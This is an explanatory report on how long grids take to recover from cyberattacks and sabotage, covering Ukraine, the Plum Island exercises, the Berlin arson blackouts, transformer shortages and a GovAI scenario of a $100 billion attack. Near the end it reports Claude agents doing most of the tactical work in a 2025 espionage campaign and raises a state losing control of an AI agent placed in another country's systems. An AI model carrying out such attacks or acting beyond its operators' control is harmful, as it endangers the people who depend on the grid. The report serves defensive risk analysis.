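Telephones are vulnerable even without an attack, because they also lose power in a blackout. The panel recommends that grid operators and the most important power plants have voice and data links that do not depend on public networks and can run for at least 24 hours. That would have covered Spain's restoration with about five hours to spare, but it would not cover a manual restoration that took more than a day.

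Trusted control systems are the aid least likely to survive a cyberattack, because hackers cause blackouts by taking them over. Ukrainian crews managed without them in 2015, but they had only about 50 substations to visit. The company e-distribución has nearly 1,100, some on islands that kept their supply, and its 750 field staff could not have been at all the others at once. They would have had to drive between substations with the traffic lights out, take instructions over failing phones and do by hand much of the switching that the control centres did remotely.

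It is hard to estimate how much longer that would have taken, because no publicly known blackout has involved losing both the grid and its controls on a national scale. Ukraine's operators lost their controls while the transmission grid stayed live. Spain's whole grid went down, but its operators kept their controls.

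## The Plum Island exercises: restarting a grid while the attack continues

Between 2018 and 2020, American utility workers practised restarting a small working grid while a team of professional hackers, still in its controls, tried to stop them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, built the grid on Plum Island, off the eastern end of Long Island in New York.

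The exercises were part of a research programme called Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS), which DARPA (2015) announced nine days before the first Ukrainian blackout. Its goal was to restore power within seven days of an attack that overwhelmed a utility's own ability to recover. DARPA expected engineers to restore power eventually without new tools, but warned that this "could take many weeks" (FedTech, 2015). Both figures were judgements, since no such attack had yet happened.

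### The test grid

DARPA held seven exercises, the first two in laboratories and the other five on the island. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes a test grid with overhead lines, substations small enough to fit in trailers, and 40 or 50 circuit breakers. The lines carried live power, so a mistake could cause a real blackout, but only on the test grid, which was separate from the island's own supply.

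The best-documented exercise ran from 1 to 7 November 2018, and journalists visited on the sixth day. More than 100 people took part, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*. Grid operators from several American utilities ran two fictional companies, Utility A and Utility B, while a red team played the attackers. Seven research groups brought experimental tools for finding infected equipment, isolating healthy equipment and diagnosing the attack.

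In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month, long enough to drain the backup batteries at power plants and substations. The energy secretary had ordered Utility B to keep one building supplied no matter what. The order tested a real emergency power that Congress had created three years earlier (Sobczak, 2018, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*). The building was a derelict laboratory with fan-driven inflatable figures on top, which sagged whenever the power failed. Each company had to start from a diesel generator, energise one substation after another, and then connect its grid to the other company's.

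### Seven days in November 2018

Utility B's staff assumed that they could not trust the computers, so they began by sending workers out to operate switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done in 2015. The workers restored power to the building and the substation that served it.

The participants also lost a whole day to a false alarm, when researchers mistook an irregularity in the grid's operation for an attack by the red team. By the sixth day the two companies had synchronised their grids and were struggling to keep them stable. Rain had stopped the researchers from flying a balloon that could detect where power was flowing.

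Then the red team released a wiper, and the defenders had to rebuild much of the network's configuration. Utility B lost power, so the operators had to bring electricity to the building from Utility A, one substation at a time. They managed it by the end of the seventh day, according to Walter Weiss, who ran the programme for DARPA.

The exercise does not show that utilities could meet the seven-day goal. The red team made its attacks harder whenever the defenders did well, and it had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise. Defense One concluded that the operators were almost bound to succeed by a narrow margin. The exercise also began a month into the fictional blackout. On the other hand, real crews would work in shifts around the clock, while participants went back to their hotels each evening, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers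 Come for the Electrical Grid*.

### Why a continuing attack slows every step

A month before the exercise, Tim Yardley, who led the design of the test grid at the University of Illinois, testified before a US Senate committee. Landis+Gyr, a maker of electricity meters, quotes Yardley as saying that utilities were prepared for the logistics of a traditional black start, but he feared they were not prepared for one in which they could no longer trust their own systems. The eight grid companies that FERC interviewed in 2017 were more confident, but they had mostly considered unavailable systems rather than false readings.

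False information slows the first step, which is finding out what has power. If a screen wrongly shows that a substation is live, nobody goes to restore it, and an area can stay dark. Operators therefore need a second source for important readings. Some of the RADICS tools measured the grid's physical state directly instead of relying on its digital signals. Without such tools, someone has to check the equipment in person. The Spanish company e-distribución could hardly have kept up its 19 switching operations a minute in 2025 if staff had first had to confirm each reading on site.

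Next, the defenders have to clean or isolate each substation before they connect it to the rest. Craig Miller, whose team at the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association took part in the exercises, writes in T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) that a repaired device could be reinfected almost at once if it was connected to an infected one. The restored area can therefore grow only as fast as specialists can check each addition. If a team needed four hours for each substation, ten teams working around the clock would take about 18 days to finish e-distribución's nearly 1,100 substations.

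Defenders then have to guard the area they have restored. During one exercise they got the whole grid running, but it collapsed again moments later. Brian Lynn, a trainer at PJM who advised DARPA, told Bloomberg Businessweek that recovering from a cyberattack was like repairing hurricane damage "while it's still on top of you", because crews kept wondering whether they had missed something. Even a low miss rate would justify that worry. If specialists miss one infection in every hundred, and 50 substations are infected, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one stays infected.

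Bloomberg Businessweek reports that repeated attacks of this kind could stretch a blackout from hours to weeks. Repeated collapses alone would probably not make it last that long. If each restart took 12 hours and had an even chance of failing just before the end, operators would need an average of two attempts, or 24 hours. Even if nine attempts in ten failed, the average would be five days. An outage of several weeks becomes more plausible if crews also have to search and clean the equipment after every collapse, or if the collapses damage it.

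Manual switching avoids some of this work. Most breakers ignore remote commands while a technician has them under local control, according to T&D World, so crews can restore a substation before anyone has cleaned its computers. They would still have to check the protection systems, which are often computers too. Manual switching also ties up staff until the utility trusts its computers again, which took months in Ukraine.

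The tools used on Plum Island often needed adjustment by their inventors, who were based across the water, so the operators waited an hour or two for the next ferry. Defense One expects that in a real attack on many utilities, operators could wait days for the few experts available.

### The cost of a false alarm

Weiss blamed the lost day partly on the setting, since researchers who spend a week on an island waiting for attacks become "pretty paranoid". But a real attack would make operators suspicious too, and many faults during a restart could look like sabotage. If the Spanish and Portuguese operators had suspected hackers in 2025, they might have stopped to investigate each failed plant and faulty breaker.

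Operators lose time if they investigate everything, but missing a real attack can be worse because they may lose the grid again. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant restarted their turbine while the intruders were still in the network.

Automated detection can help with this. Several of the RADICS tools used machine learning to distinguish normal from suspicious activity. One sensor picked up a controller's radio emissions and compared them with those produced by the controller's usual software. In its first exercise the sensor was not reliable enough for real-time use, but by the last one it was contributing alerts, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). A black start is a hard test for tools that monitor the grid's traffic, because very little about the grid is normal then. A tool trained only on data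 from ordinary days will probably raise more false alarms during a black start, when operators have the least time for them.

### What the programme delivered

RADICS ended in 2020 after five years and $118 million. In its closing statement, DARPA described the final exercise as proof that the tools could catch threats on a grid. The statement gave no restoration time, so there is no public evidence that the programme met its seven-day goal.

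The tools became easier to use. In 2018 Weiss challenged the researchers to make them simple enough for someone without cyber training to operate from a manual. In the final exercise, in October 2020, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves. By then the test grid had grown to three fictional utilities, which had to work out how to supply one another.

Some of the technology reached real utilities, which by 2021 were using SecureSmart, a commercial system from Perspecta Labs that detects intrusions into wireless networks. The rural cooperatives' association had installed its own monitoring system at three cooperatives by early 2020 and planned to test it at up to 40 utilities. Miller, whose team developed the association's system, wrote that it had given an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise up to then. In 2022 the association was still introducing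 a related tool, Essence, to its members.

These are monitoring systems that a utility installs before an attack. DARPA had originally asked for tools that would work without any prior installation, which a small utility would need after a surprise attack. DARPA did not explain who would keep such equipment ready or bring it to a blacked-out utility.

DARPA also left two problems for further work. First, investigators have no built-in way to examine most grid devices after an attack, and removing a device from a working grid is difficult. SRI International, a research institute, was designing a port that would let authorised staff inspect a device in place. Second, a utility without its control-centre software has to rebuild its computer model of the grid by hand, which DARPA says takes several days to weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that does this in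 minutes on a laptop. If it works as well with the incomplete data left after an attack, it could save more time than any of the detection tools.

The Energy Department has continued the exercises as training for utilities under the name Liberty Eclipse, according to Idaho National Laboratory. But the original programme involved 12 to 15 companies, depending on the source, a tiny share of those that run the American grid. In 2022 Lynn worried that even the participants would lose their skills, since most were no longer involved.

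### Communication problems and GridEx

Some of the delay on Plum Island arose because people were not used to working together. Donnie Bielak, a colleague of Lynn's at PJM, recalled a shift operator who arrived telling the "cyber nerds" to keep their hands off. Such operators later worked closely with the security experts. In the 2018 exercise, the two fictional utilities began sharing threat reports only after a few days. American utilities have long lent each other repair crews after storms, but in a cyberattack a utility also needs to be warned before it connects to an infected neighbour.

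GridEx tests this kind of coordination on a much larger scale. NERC's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, has run the exercise every two years since 2011. Utilities and government agencies across North America respond to hypothetical cyber and physical attacks, and the organisers make the scenario harder than participants can handle. According to the American Public Power Association, more than 370 organisations took part on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023. Senior officials discussed a similar emergency the next day.

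NERC published its findings in March 2026. According to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, one recommendation was to improve communication between the reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across whole regions, and the industry council that deals with the government on behalf of utilities. NERC wanted the two to keep coordinating in a large emergency. If they lost touch, the government might order power for a military base or hospital without knowing which lines the operators could safely energise.

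Participants also complained that government agencies gave them differing guidance on drones, Utility Dive reports. Utilities were unsure which detection equipment they could legally use. Exercises are a good way to find such questions before an emergency, when they are much easier to settle.

### How much the exercises can prove

GridEx is weaker evidence on restoration times. Participants know the dates months ahead and can have their best people on duty. Graham explains in *GridEx VIII* that E-ISAC also offers small utilities a shortened version in which they choose the events that suit them. Utilities can use GridEx to meet mandatory testing requirements, which may tempt some to choose events they can handle.

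The Plum Island operators had to restore real power, but they too knew when the exercise would start, and the tools' inventors were nearby to help. Their grid was also small, with about as many breakers as the number of substations the Ukrainian companies lost in 2015. In other respects, the exercise was harsher than a real attack is likely to be. It began with drained batteries and compromised equipment, and the attackers kept coming up with new attacks. Few real attackers could sustain that for a week against a whole region.

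AI might change this by doing much of the skilled work needed to sustain an attack for many hours. The last RADICS exercise took place before AI agents could carry out long attacks by themselves, so it offers no direct evidence of how well the defences would work against such agents. Isolating the restored equipment should still help, since it limits what any intruder can reach.

The average time a crew needs to check and clean one substation would be a more useful result than the seven days, because utilities could combine it with their own numbers of substations and trained staff to estimate how long a region would take. Neither DARPA nor the journalists who visited the island reported this average.

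## Physical sabotage: how long repairs and replacement equipment take

The best evidence on how long it takes to repair large grid equipment comes from physical sabotage, because no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed such equipment over a wide area. In four well-known sabotage attacks in the United States and Germany, no customer was without power for much more than four days. Repairs took longer, up to several months, and a new transformer can take years to arrive.

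| Attack | Customers who lost power | Longest time without power | Full repair | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Few or none | Little or none | About 4 weeks | Power took other routes |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 | About 4 days | Unclear | Few other routes, so customers waited for repairs |
| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 | About 60 hours | Unclear | Switching to other routes, then repairs |
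| Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours | Months | Switching to other routes, then a temporary line |

### Damage without a blackout, and a blackout that lasted four days

The attack on the Metcalf substation damaged 17 large transformers but caused no large outage. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent power through other parts of its network and asked nearby power plants to produce more. Repairs took 27 days, but hardly any customers had to wait for them.

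In Moore County the attackers damaged two substations that served a mostly rural area. Duke Energy, the owner, could not route power around most of the damage, so the length of the outage depended on the repairs. Crews finished in four days, which is too little time to order and receive a large transformer, so they must have repaired the equipment or found replacements nearby.

The Metcalf attack seriously damaged equipment, but customers barely noticed. The number of damaged transformers is therefore a poor way to estimate how long an outage will last without also knowing what else can carry the power.

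The Moore County outage affected a fifth as many customers as the blackout hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015. But it lasted so much longer that it could have reached a total of 180,000 customer-days without power, about three times Ukraine's total.

### Berlin's hundred hours

Two arson attacks on Berlin's grid within four months caused the city's longest power cuts in decades, according to *Working together for greater resilience* (2026), an update from the city's grid company, Stromnetz Berlin. The second attack is the best documented of these cases, because the city's parliament questioned the people in charge of the repairs and the mayor appointed a commission to review the response.

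The Berlin blackout began shortly before six on the morning of Saturday 3 January 2026, in snow and frost. More than 100,000 people lived in the affected households, according to the commission's report, *Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues). The damaged cables supplied six substations, but four of them kept running on other connections. The last customers had power again at 14:10 on Wednesday 7 January, according to the transcript of the parliamentary hearing (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026).

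Switching to other parts of the network had restored power to about 7,000 households by 3:30 on Sunday morning, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *after the fire* (2026). Later that day, about 31,000 were still without power, as Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supplies to 4,000 more customers and 180 businesses were restored* (2026) reports. Progress then slowed, and about 24,700 households were still without power at midday on Tuesday, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). More than half of the affected households needed a new line before their power could be restored.

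If the number of households without power fell steadily between these updates, the average household's outage lasted about three days. For 100,000 people, that is roughly 300,000 person-days, about a quarter less than if everyone had waited the full hundred hours.

The new line was temporary. Nearly 200 people from Stromnetz Berlin and its contractors worked on the repairs, including cable specialists from Hamburg and Austria. They laid more than 300 metres of high-voltage cable. Some of the joints needed temperatures above freezing, so crews built heated shelters over them. The trucks that brought the cable needed special permission to drive on a Saturday.

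On the first afternoon, engineers decided to prepare two separate repairs, either of which could restore supply by itself. The city promised power by Thursday afternoon, when the slower repair was due to be ready. The faster one passed its tests early on Wednesday, and customers got their power back a day sooner than promised. Crews then slowed their work on the other repair because everyone already had power, and it was ready on Friday evening. Spain's grid operator, unlike the city, had given too optimistic an estimate in 2025.

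Engineers in Berlin did not reach the site until about half past ten on Saturday, because firefighters had to put out the fire, the cables had to cool and the police had to secure evidence. The wait took up about four hours of the roughly 100-hour outage. The US National Research Council's *Restoration of the Electric Power System After an Attack* (2012) had warned that a conflict between repair crews and investigators could seriously delay restoration. Such a delay would matter more after an attack on many sites, since each would need its own investigators.

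### The second route that was not finished

Erik Landeck, the head of Stromnetz Berlin, told Berlin's state parliament that the company had known about the weak point and had been working on it. Every substation had two supply routes, but here parts of both ran close together. The company had moved one set of cables at the end of 2024 and was about to move the second. Landeck said that if it had finished, everyone would have had power back quickly, even with the same damage.

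The grid's designers had planned for technical faults, which usually disable one component at a time, but a deliberate attack can disable several at once. Landeck said the company had the money to separate the routes afterwards, and that permits to dig up public streets were part of the delay. If so, faster permits might have helped these customers more than faster repair crews.

Permanent repairs are taking much longer than restoring power did. Workers had removed the last damaged cables by 10 February, and the company expected the remaining work to take months, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026). The two temporary lines will stay in use until the repairs are finished. Customers have a normal supply, and the second line gives some protection if the first fails.

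### What ran short during the outage

Berlin's waterworks and hospitals had backup generators, and the water supply never stopped. But Broemme and colleagues found critical shortages of generators and fuel elsewhere. One clinic used 1,800 litres of diesel in about 20 hours, so it would have needed five deliveries of that size to last the outage. Nobody had planned these deliveries. At first each organisation found its own fuel, and later the army helped.

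Gas and district heating still reached almost every building, but heating failed because many boilers and pumps lacked the 20 or 30 watts of electricity they needed to run. About 95 per cent of the city's rooftop solar systems couldn't supply that power because they can't operate without the grid.

The affected area has about 3 per cent of Berlin's population, yet generators still had to come from another German state. The commission therefore warns against using this outage to predict the effects of a larger one. If a third of the city had lost power, ten times as many people would have needed help, and there probably wouldn't have been enough generators to match. The commission wants the city's essential services to be able to run on their own for ten days by 2029. That is more than twice as long as the January outage, a sensible margin if crews have to repair several places at once.

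### Ukraine: when the damage keeps coming

In the American and German cases, crews could restore power before anyone attacked again. In Ukraine, repeated missile and drone strikes since October 2022 have caused new damage before crews could finish repairing the old.

Even then, operators could restart the grid quickly. Strikes on 23 November 2022 cut power to most of Ukraine and disconnected its nuclear plants, which were back on the grid within about two days. But the grid could no longer carry enough power for everyone. Ukrainians had scheduled outages of several hours at a time for much of that winter, until repairs, milder weather and a pause in the worst strikes allowed the country to end the outages in early 2023. Scheduled outages resumed after further strikes in 2024, which destroyed power plants as well.

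Crews worked much faster than in peacetime, but a shortage of equipment was the main limit on repairs. Much of Ukraine's high-voltage grid runs at voltages that most of Europe does not use, so many of the transformers that allies could spare were incompatible. Each transformer that crews installed also left one fewer for repairs after the next strike.

The war is a poor model for sabotage by a small group, which could hardly keep up attacks on this scale for years. But it suggests that in a long emergency, most people would probably have power for part of each day, and few places would be completely dark for months.

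### Why large transformers take years to replace

Large transformers set the outer limit on full recovery because they are the slowest part of a grid to replace.

Most large power transformers are custom designs, according to the National Research Council, so a spare from one substation may not work in another. They are expensive and seldom fail, so utilities have little reason to keep many spares. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and moving one can require a special railway wagon, reinforced roads and weeks of planning. Installation normally takes weeks more.

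Few factories make large transformers. Imports have historically supplied about 80 per cent of those in the United States, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores, according to Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026), in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*. Foreign factories also have other customers, and demand has risen worldwide.

According to NERC, the typical wait for a transformer in 2024 was roughly 120 weeks, and the wait for large ones was up to 210 weeks. In September 2026, Derentz and colleagues still used these figures and described the wait as several years. They also say that utilities report paying four to six times as much for transformers as before 2022. There is little sign that the shortage has eased.

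These waits are for ordinary orders. After a disaster, a government could ask manufacturers to fill a damaged utility's orders first. That would help if a few transformers were lost, but if many were, the damaged utilities would still have to wait for one another's orders to be filled.

### A two-year wait is not a two-year blackout

An outage lasts as long as the wait for a new transformer only if nothing else can supply the customers, which is unusual. The National Research Council notes that a large city substation may be able to meet peak demand after losing one or even two of its transformers. At Metcalf, the rest of the network met demand without the damaged transformers. In Berlin, a temporary line replaced cables that will take months to restore.

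If the remaining equipment can't meet all the demand, grid operators can rotate outages among customers. Suppose a region is short of 10 per cent of its power and has to wait 120 weeks for new transformers. If the outages were shared evenly, each customer would lose power for about two and a half hours a day. That adds up to 84 days over the whole wait, far more than anyone in Berlin endured, but refrigerators and water pumps remain usable when each day's outage is that short. The total would probably be lower, because many grids would be short of power only at the busiest hours.

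Customers can also use less power. During a month-long power failure in the business district of Auckland, New Zealand, in 1998, the utility asked firms to remove some lamps, run their air conditioning differently and switch off idle office machines. Together with rolling outages, these measures halved the targeted demand, from 150 to 75 megawatts. Offices waste a good deal of power, so they can halve their use much more easily than homes can in a cold winter.

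Broken transformers would therefore cause a blackout of many weeks only if the damage were so widespread that other routes, temporary connections and spares could not supply even part of the area. The American and German attacks did far less damage than that, and the campaign against Ukraine mostly led to power rationing.

### How many spares there are

Utilities can shorten the wait by sharing spares. The main American scheme that the National Research Council reviewed, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, had 47 member utilities, representing more than 60 per cent of federally regulated transmission systems. Each member had to keep a quota of spares and, in an emergency, sell them to another member at a set price.

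That describes how many companies had joined, not how many spare transformers they had. The Council said there were too few spares to replace all the transformers an attack might destroy, and that crews could not move them fast enough. Its figures are old because it finished the report in 2007, though it did not publish it until 2012. Other sharing schemes have started since then, but new transformers have also become harder to get.

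The rules could also delay transformer sharing after a cyberattack. Members had to share only if terrorists had disabled a substation and the president had declared an emergency. In Berlin it was clear within hours that someone had started the fire, but after the attack on the smaller Polish heat and power plant, investigators needed more than three months to establish the cause. Members could still lend a transformer voluntarily, and most probably would if a city had lost power, but they would not have to until officials agreed on the cause, which makes the scheme badly suited to an attack that looks like an accident.

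Another solution is a transformer that fits in more places. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American industry's research organisation, designed a "recovery transformer" about 25 per cent lighter and smaller than a normal one. Crews could install it in about 48 hours instead of weeks. It wastes more energy, which would make it too expensive for everyday use but acceptable in an emergency.

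The institute struggled to raise money for it. Any single utility is unlikely to suffer such an attack, so none has much reason to pay, even though the whole country would benefit. The Council thought governments should share the cost. That still seems right, and the same reasoning applies to any stock of spares that a utility hopes never to use.

### The American order of August 2026

On 26 August 2026, President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. His order lets the energy secretary block purchases of equipment linked to hostile countries if the purchases pose an undue risk of sabotage, remote interference or a cut-off in supply. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), covers substation transformers, circuit breakers, industrial controllers and many other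 kinds of equipment on the high-voltage grid, but not local distribution equipment.

Not much has changed yet. The order bans a purchase of foreign equipment only after the energy secretary has made a formal finding about it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and the order's wording supports this reading. The American Public Power Association describes the order more broadly, as a ban on imports of foreign equipment. The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish the rules, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.

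The rules on components may affect repair times the most. The United States could still buy whole transformers from allies, but Derentz and colleagues warn that these often contain Chinese parts. If the department bans any transformer with such a part, utilities will have fewer suppliers and wait longer. If it bans only parts that someone could reach remotely, such as digital monitors, the effect on supply should be small. Manufacturers have asked for clearer rules on software, whose origin can be hard to establish, according to Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency*.

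The secretary can also order utilities to disconnect or remove equipment they already have, after considering whether secure replacements are available. Replacements often won't be available, because the wait for them is two to four years. A utility that had to replace working transformers would use up spares it might need after an attack.

The order tells officials to favour American-made equipment in federal purchases, which could eventually shorten waits. But it provides no money for factories and sets up no national stock of transformers. Manufacturers may also hesitate to invest because the next president can withdraw the order. In 2020, during Trump's first term, a similar order led to a ban on certain Chinese equipment at utilities that supply important defence sites. When President Joe Biden took office, he suspended the ban, and he later revoked it.

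### Could a cyberattack do comparable damage?

The National Research Council concluded that power could usually be restored faster after a cyberattack than after a well-planned physical attack. It accepted that some cyberattacks could damage important equipment, but expected the damage to be more limited. The Council said recovery could still be slow if malicious software spread so widely that utilities had to reinstall large numbers of systems, perhaps more than once. It could also be slow if a cyberattack broke important equipment, because replacing it would take as long as after physical sabotage.

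Later attacks fit this judgement. The hackers in Kyiv in 2016 caused no lasting damage, and those in Poland ruined only small control devices. The Ukrainian companies that went months without remote control are an example of the first exception.

The Council's experts could not have considered AI agents that carry out long attacks by themselves, so their view is better evidence about the past than about the next few years. More recent official documents do not settle the matter. The August 2026 order warns that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors", but it cites no case of anyone using one to damage a grid. In Berlin, one of Broemme and colleagues' planning scenarios is a cyberattack that disables control systems for several days, possibly together with physical sabotage. They do not estimate how likely it is.

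Physical sabotage combined with a cyberattack would be worse than either alone. Berlin's engineers reconnected 14,000 households by Sunday afternoon, mostly by switching power through other parts of the network, which they could do because their controls still worked. Without those controls, crews would have had to find the working routes and switch them by hand while others were still repairing the cables.

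## What a 100-billion-dollar grid attack would require

No cyberattack has yet left a whole region without power for days, so estimates of the worst case have to come from scenarios. In July 2026 the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which presents a scenario where a cyberattack on the American grid causes $100 billion of economic damage.

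GovAI estimates that a 100-billion-dollar attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. It thinks the most capable states may already be able to do this. For other attackers, the main obstacle is the amount of coordinated work, and AI agents might take over much of it.

### How large the attack would be

A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, so $100 billion of damage would be about $143 per person-day. The American grid serves more than 330 million people, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, so the blackout would affect nearly a third of the country.

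The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off power to up to 225,000 customers for about three hours, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). At 2.5 people per customer, that is roughly 70,000 person-days without power. GovAI's scenario is 10,000 times larger, which is why GovAI describes the attack as four orders of magnitude beyond any on record. If the Ukrainian outage lasted six hours, the scenario would still be 5,000 times larger.

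| Event or scenario | Person-days without power | Compared with Ukraine in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 70,000 | 1 |
| Berlin, January 2026 (sabotage) | 300,000 | 4 times |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | 23 million | 330 times |
| $10 billion attack, at $143 per person-day | 70 million | 1,000 times |
| India, 2012 (accident) | At most 310 million | At most 4,400 times |
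| GovAI's $100 billion attack | 700 million | 10,000 times |

Only accidental blackouts have come close to this size. India's blackout affected six times as many people as GovAI's scenario but ended within half a day. A grid can collapse on a huge scale without an attacker, so the harder part of a $100 billion attack would be keeping the power off for a week.

The $143 figure looks reasonable. Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group put the damage from an attack on 100,000 customers at nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is about $156 per person a day, again assuming 2.5 people per customer. But a flat daily rate is a simplification, because costs would probably rise during the week as hospitals and waterworks ran short of generator fuel.

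### The Lloyd's scenario of 2015

GovAI's scenario resembles one that the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published in 2015. In *Business Blackout*, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. *Business Blackout* estimated the loss to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, Insurance Journal reported. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of this.

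The two scenarios affect similar numbers of people, but the Lloyd's scenario costs at least 2.4 times as much, partly because recovery takes longer. The attack damages generators, and although some areas have power again within 24 hours, others wait for weeks. At GovAI's daily rate, $243 billion would mean an average of 18 days without power for all 93 million people, and $1 trillion would mean 75 days. The actual averages are probably shorter, because the Lloyd's total also includes damaged equipment and disrupted supply chains.

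There is little evidence to test the assumption that repairs would take weeks. Customers in the American and German sabotage cases got their power back within about four days, but the saboteurs did far less damage than the hackers in the Lloyd's scenario.

According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's put the likelihood of the attack at one in 200 and described it as technologically possible but not necessarily likely. If that means once in 200 years, the chance in any decade is about 5 per cent. However, insurers commonly use one-in-200 events to decide how much money to hold in reserve, so the figure is better read as a planning figure than as a forecast.

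### Why coordination is the main limit

GovAI considered attacks that damage important equipment and attacks that start and prolong a cascading blackout. It found no single technical skill that would decide whether either kind of attack succeeded. The limit appears to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

Sandworm spent 19 months preparing to black out parts of three Ukrainian regions for a few hours. To black out 100 million Americans, attackers would have to get into many more companies, whose equipment and settings differ, and be ready at all of them at about the same time.

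Secrecy also gets harder as the number of targets grows. If intruders break into 100 sites and have a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed at each, the chance that nobody notices them anywhere is about 0.6 per cent. Even if the chance at each site is 99 per cent, the overall chance is only 37 per cent. Defenders benefit from these odds only if whoever notices first warns the others, which did not happen before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

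If GovAI is right, a high score on one kind of hacking task is weak evidence that a $100 billion attack has become possible. Even AISI's industrial range, which requires several skills in a row, simulates only one small site.

### What teams of AI agents could take over

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026), a former US assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, their own secrecy rules get in the way, and they can't assemble enough experts. The shortage of experts has mattered most, and Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly by relieving it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also describes skilled labour as the main limit on the number of attacks, and one that frontier AI is removing.

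In a 2025 espionage campaign, a human operator set groups of Claude agents to work together, and the agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by themselves, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. People still chose the targets, but one operator was directing work that would once have required a team, and that is close to the kind of help GovAI's attacker would need.

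Partial success is less useful in a grid attack than in spying, though. A spy who gets into only five of 30 organisations still has files from those five, but disrupting five of the 30 sites needed for a large blackout may cause no outage at all, as the attack on Poland suggests. An attacker would therefore need agents that work reliably, as well as a large number of them.

AI systems have quickly become more reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks because they lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By May, a model had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, though not every time.

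Computing costs could become a new limit. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the strongest AI abilities take a lot of computing power to run, but predicts that this will hurt defenders more, because they have to protect everything while attackers can concentrate on a part. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full run, and at that price ten attempts at each of 100 networks would cost about $85,000. Real networks are larger and newer models may cost more, but a government could afford many times that amount.

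GovAI therefore seems right about what limits such an attack, but that limit is weakening. AI is less likely to solve the problem of predicting the attack's effects. A large grid reacts to a disturbance in ways its operators do not always foresee, as Spain's did in 2025, and attackers cannot rehearse on it without revealing themselves.

GovAI also argues that an AI system that enabled low-skilled attackers to cause $100 billion of damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. This is plausible, since a system that could run hundreds of expert operations at once would almost certainly be useful against other targets too. The argument is a good reason not to design safeguards around this scenario alone, but a weaker reason for utilities to worry less, because the grid would still be a target.

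### Retaliation, and countries already at war

The states most able to carry out such an attack have strong reasons not to. GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation significantly constrains them outside active conflict, so it is unclear whether making the attack easier for them would increase the risk. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, told Axios' *The Big One* that other countries know the United States might respond with more than a cyberattack.

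This restraint should be weaker for countries that are already fighting, and several of them have had the chance to attack a grid.

Iran has been the clearest test since American and Israeli airstrikes began in February 2026. Early in the war, CSIS wrote that Iran had carried out only limited disruptive cyberattacks, apart from one on the American medical technology company Stryker. The later attacks on water systems and a British power plant, which press reports and researchers link to Iran, caused no known blackout. Iran may have lacked the capacity for anything larger. It may also have held back for fear of losing its own electricity grid, which President Trump had threatened to strike.

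Russia, at war with Ukraine since 2022, has experienced grid hackers but has done nearly all its damage with missiles and drones.

The United States reportedly used a cyberattack to turn power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are accurate, a very capable state chose a limited outage to support a military operation. Venezuela also had little ability to retaliate, which makes the case more consistent with GovAI's argument.

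These examples suggest that war does not necessarily lead to an enormous cyberattack. They also suggest looking at attackers between GovAI's low-skilled attackers and top-tier states. A country like Iran has experienced hackers and, once at war, fewer reasons for restraint, but it may not have enough experts to attack many utilities at once. AI agents could help such a country more than they would help China, which probably has enough experts already, or an amateur, who lacks almost everything else an attack requires.

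Fear of retaliation also does not prevent accidents. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state could lose control of an AI agent it had placed in another country's systems and accidentally cause an outage. The former officials and other experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. An accidental outage would probably last much less than a week because nobody would be trying to stop operators from restoring power. The greater danger is that the victim would mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

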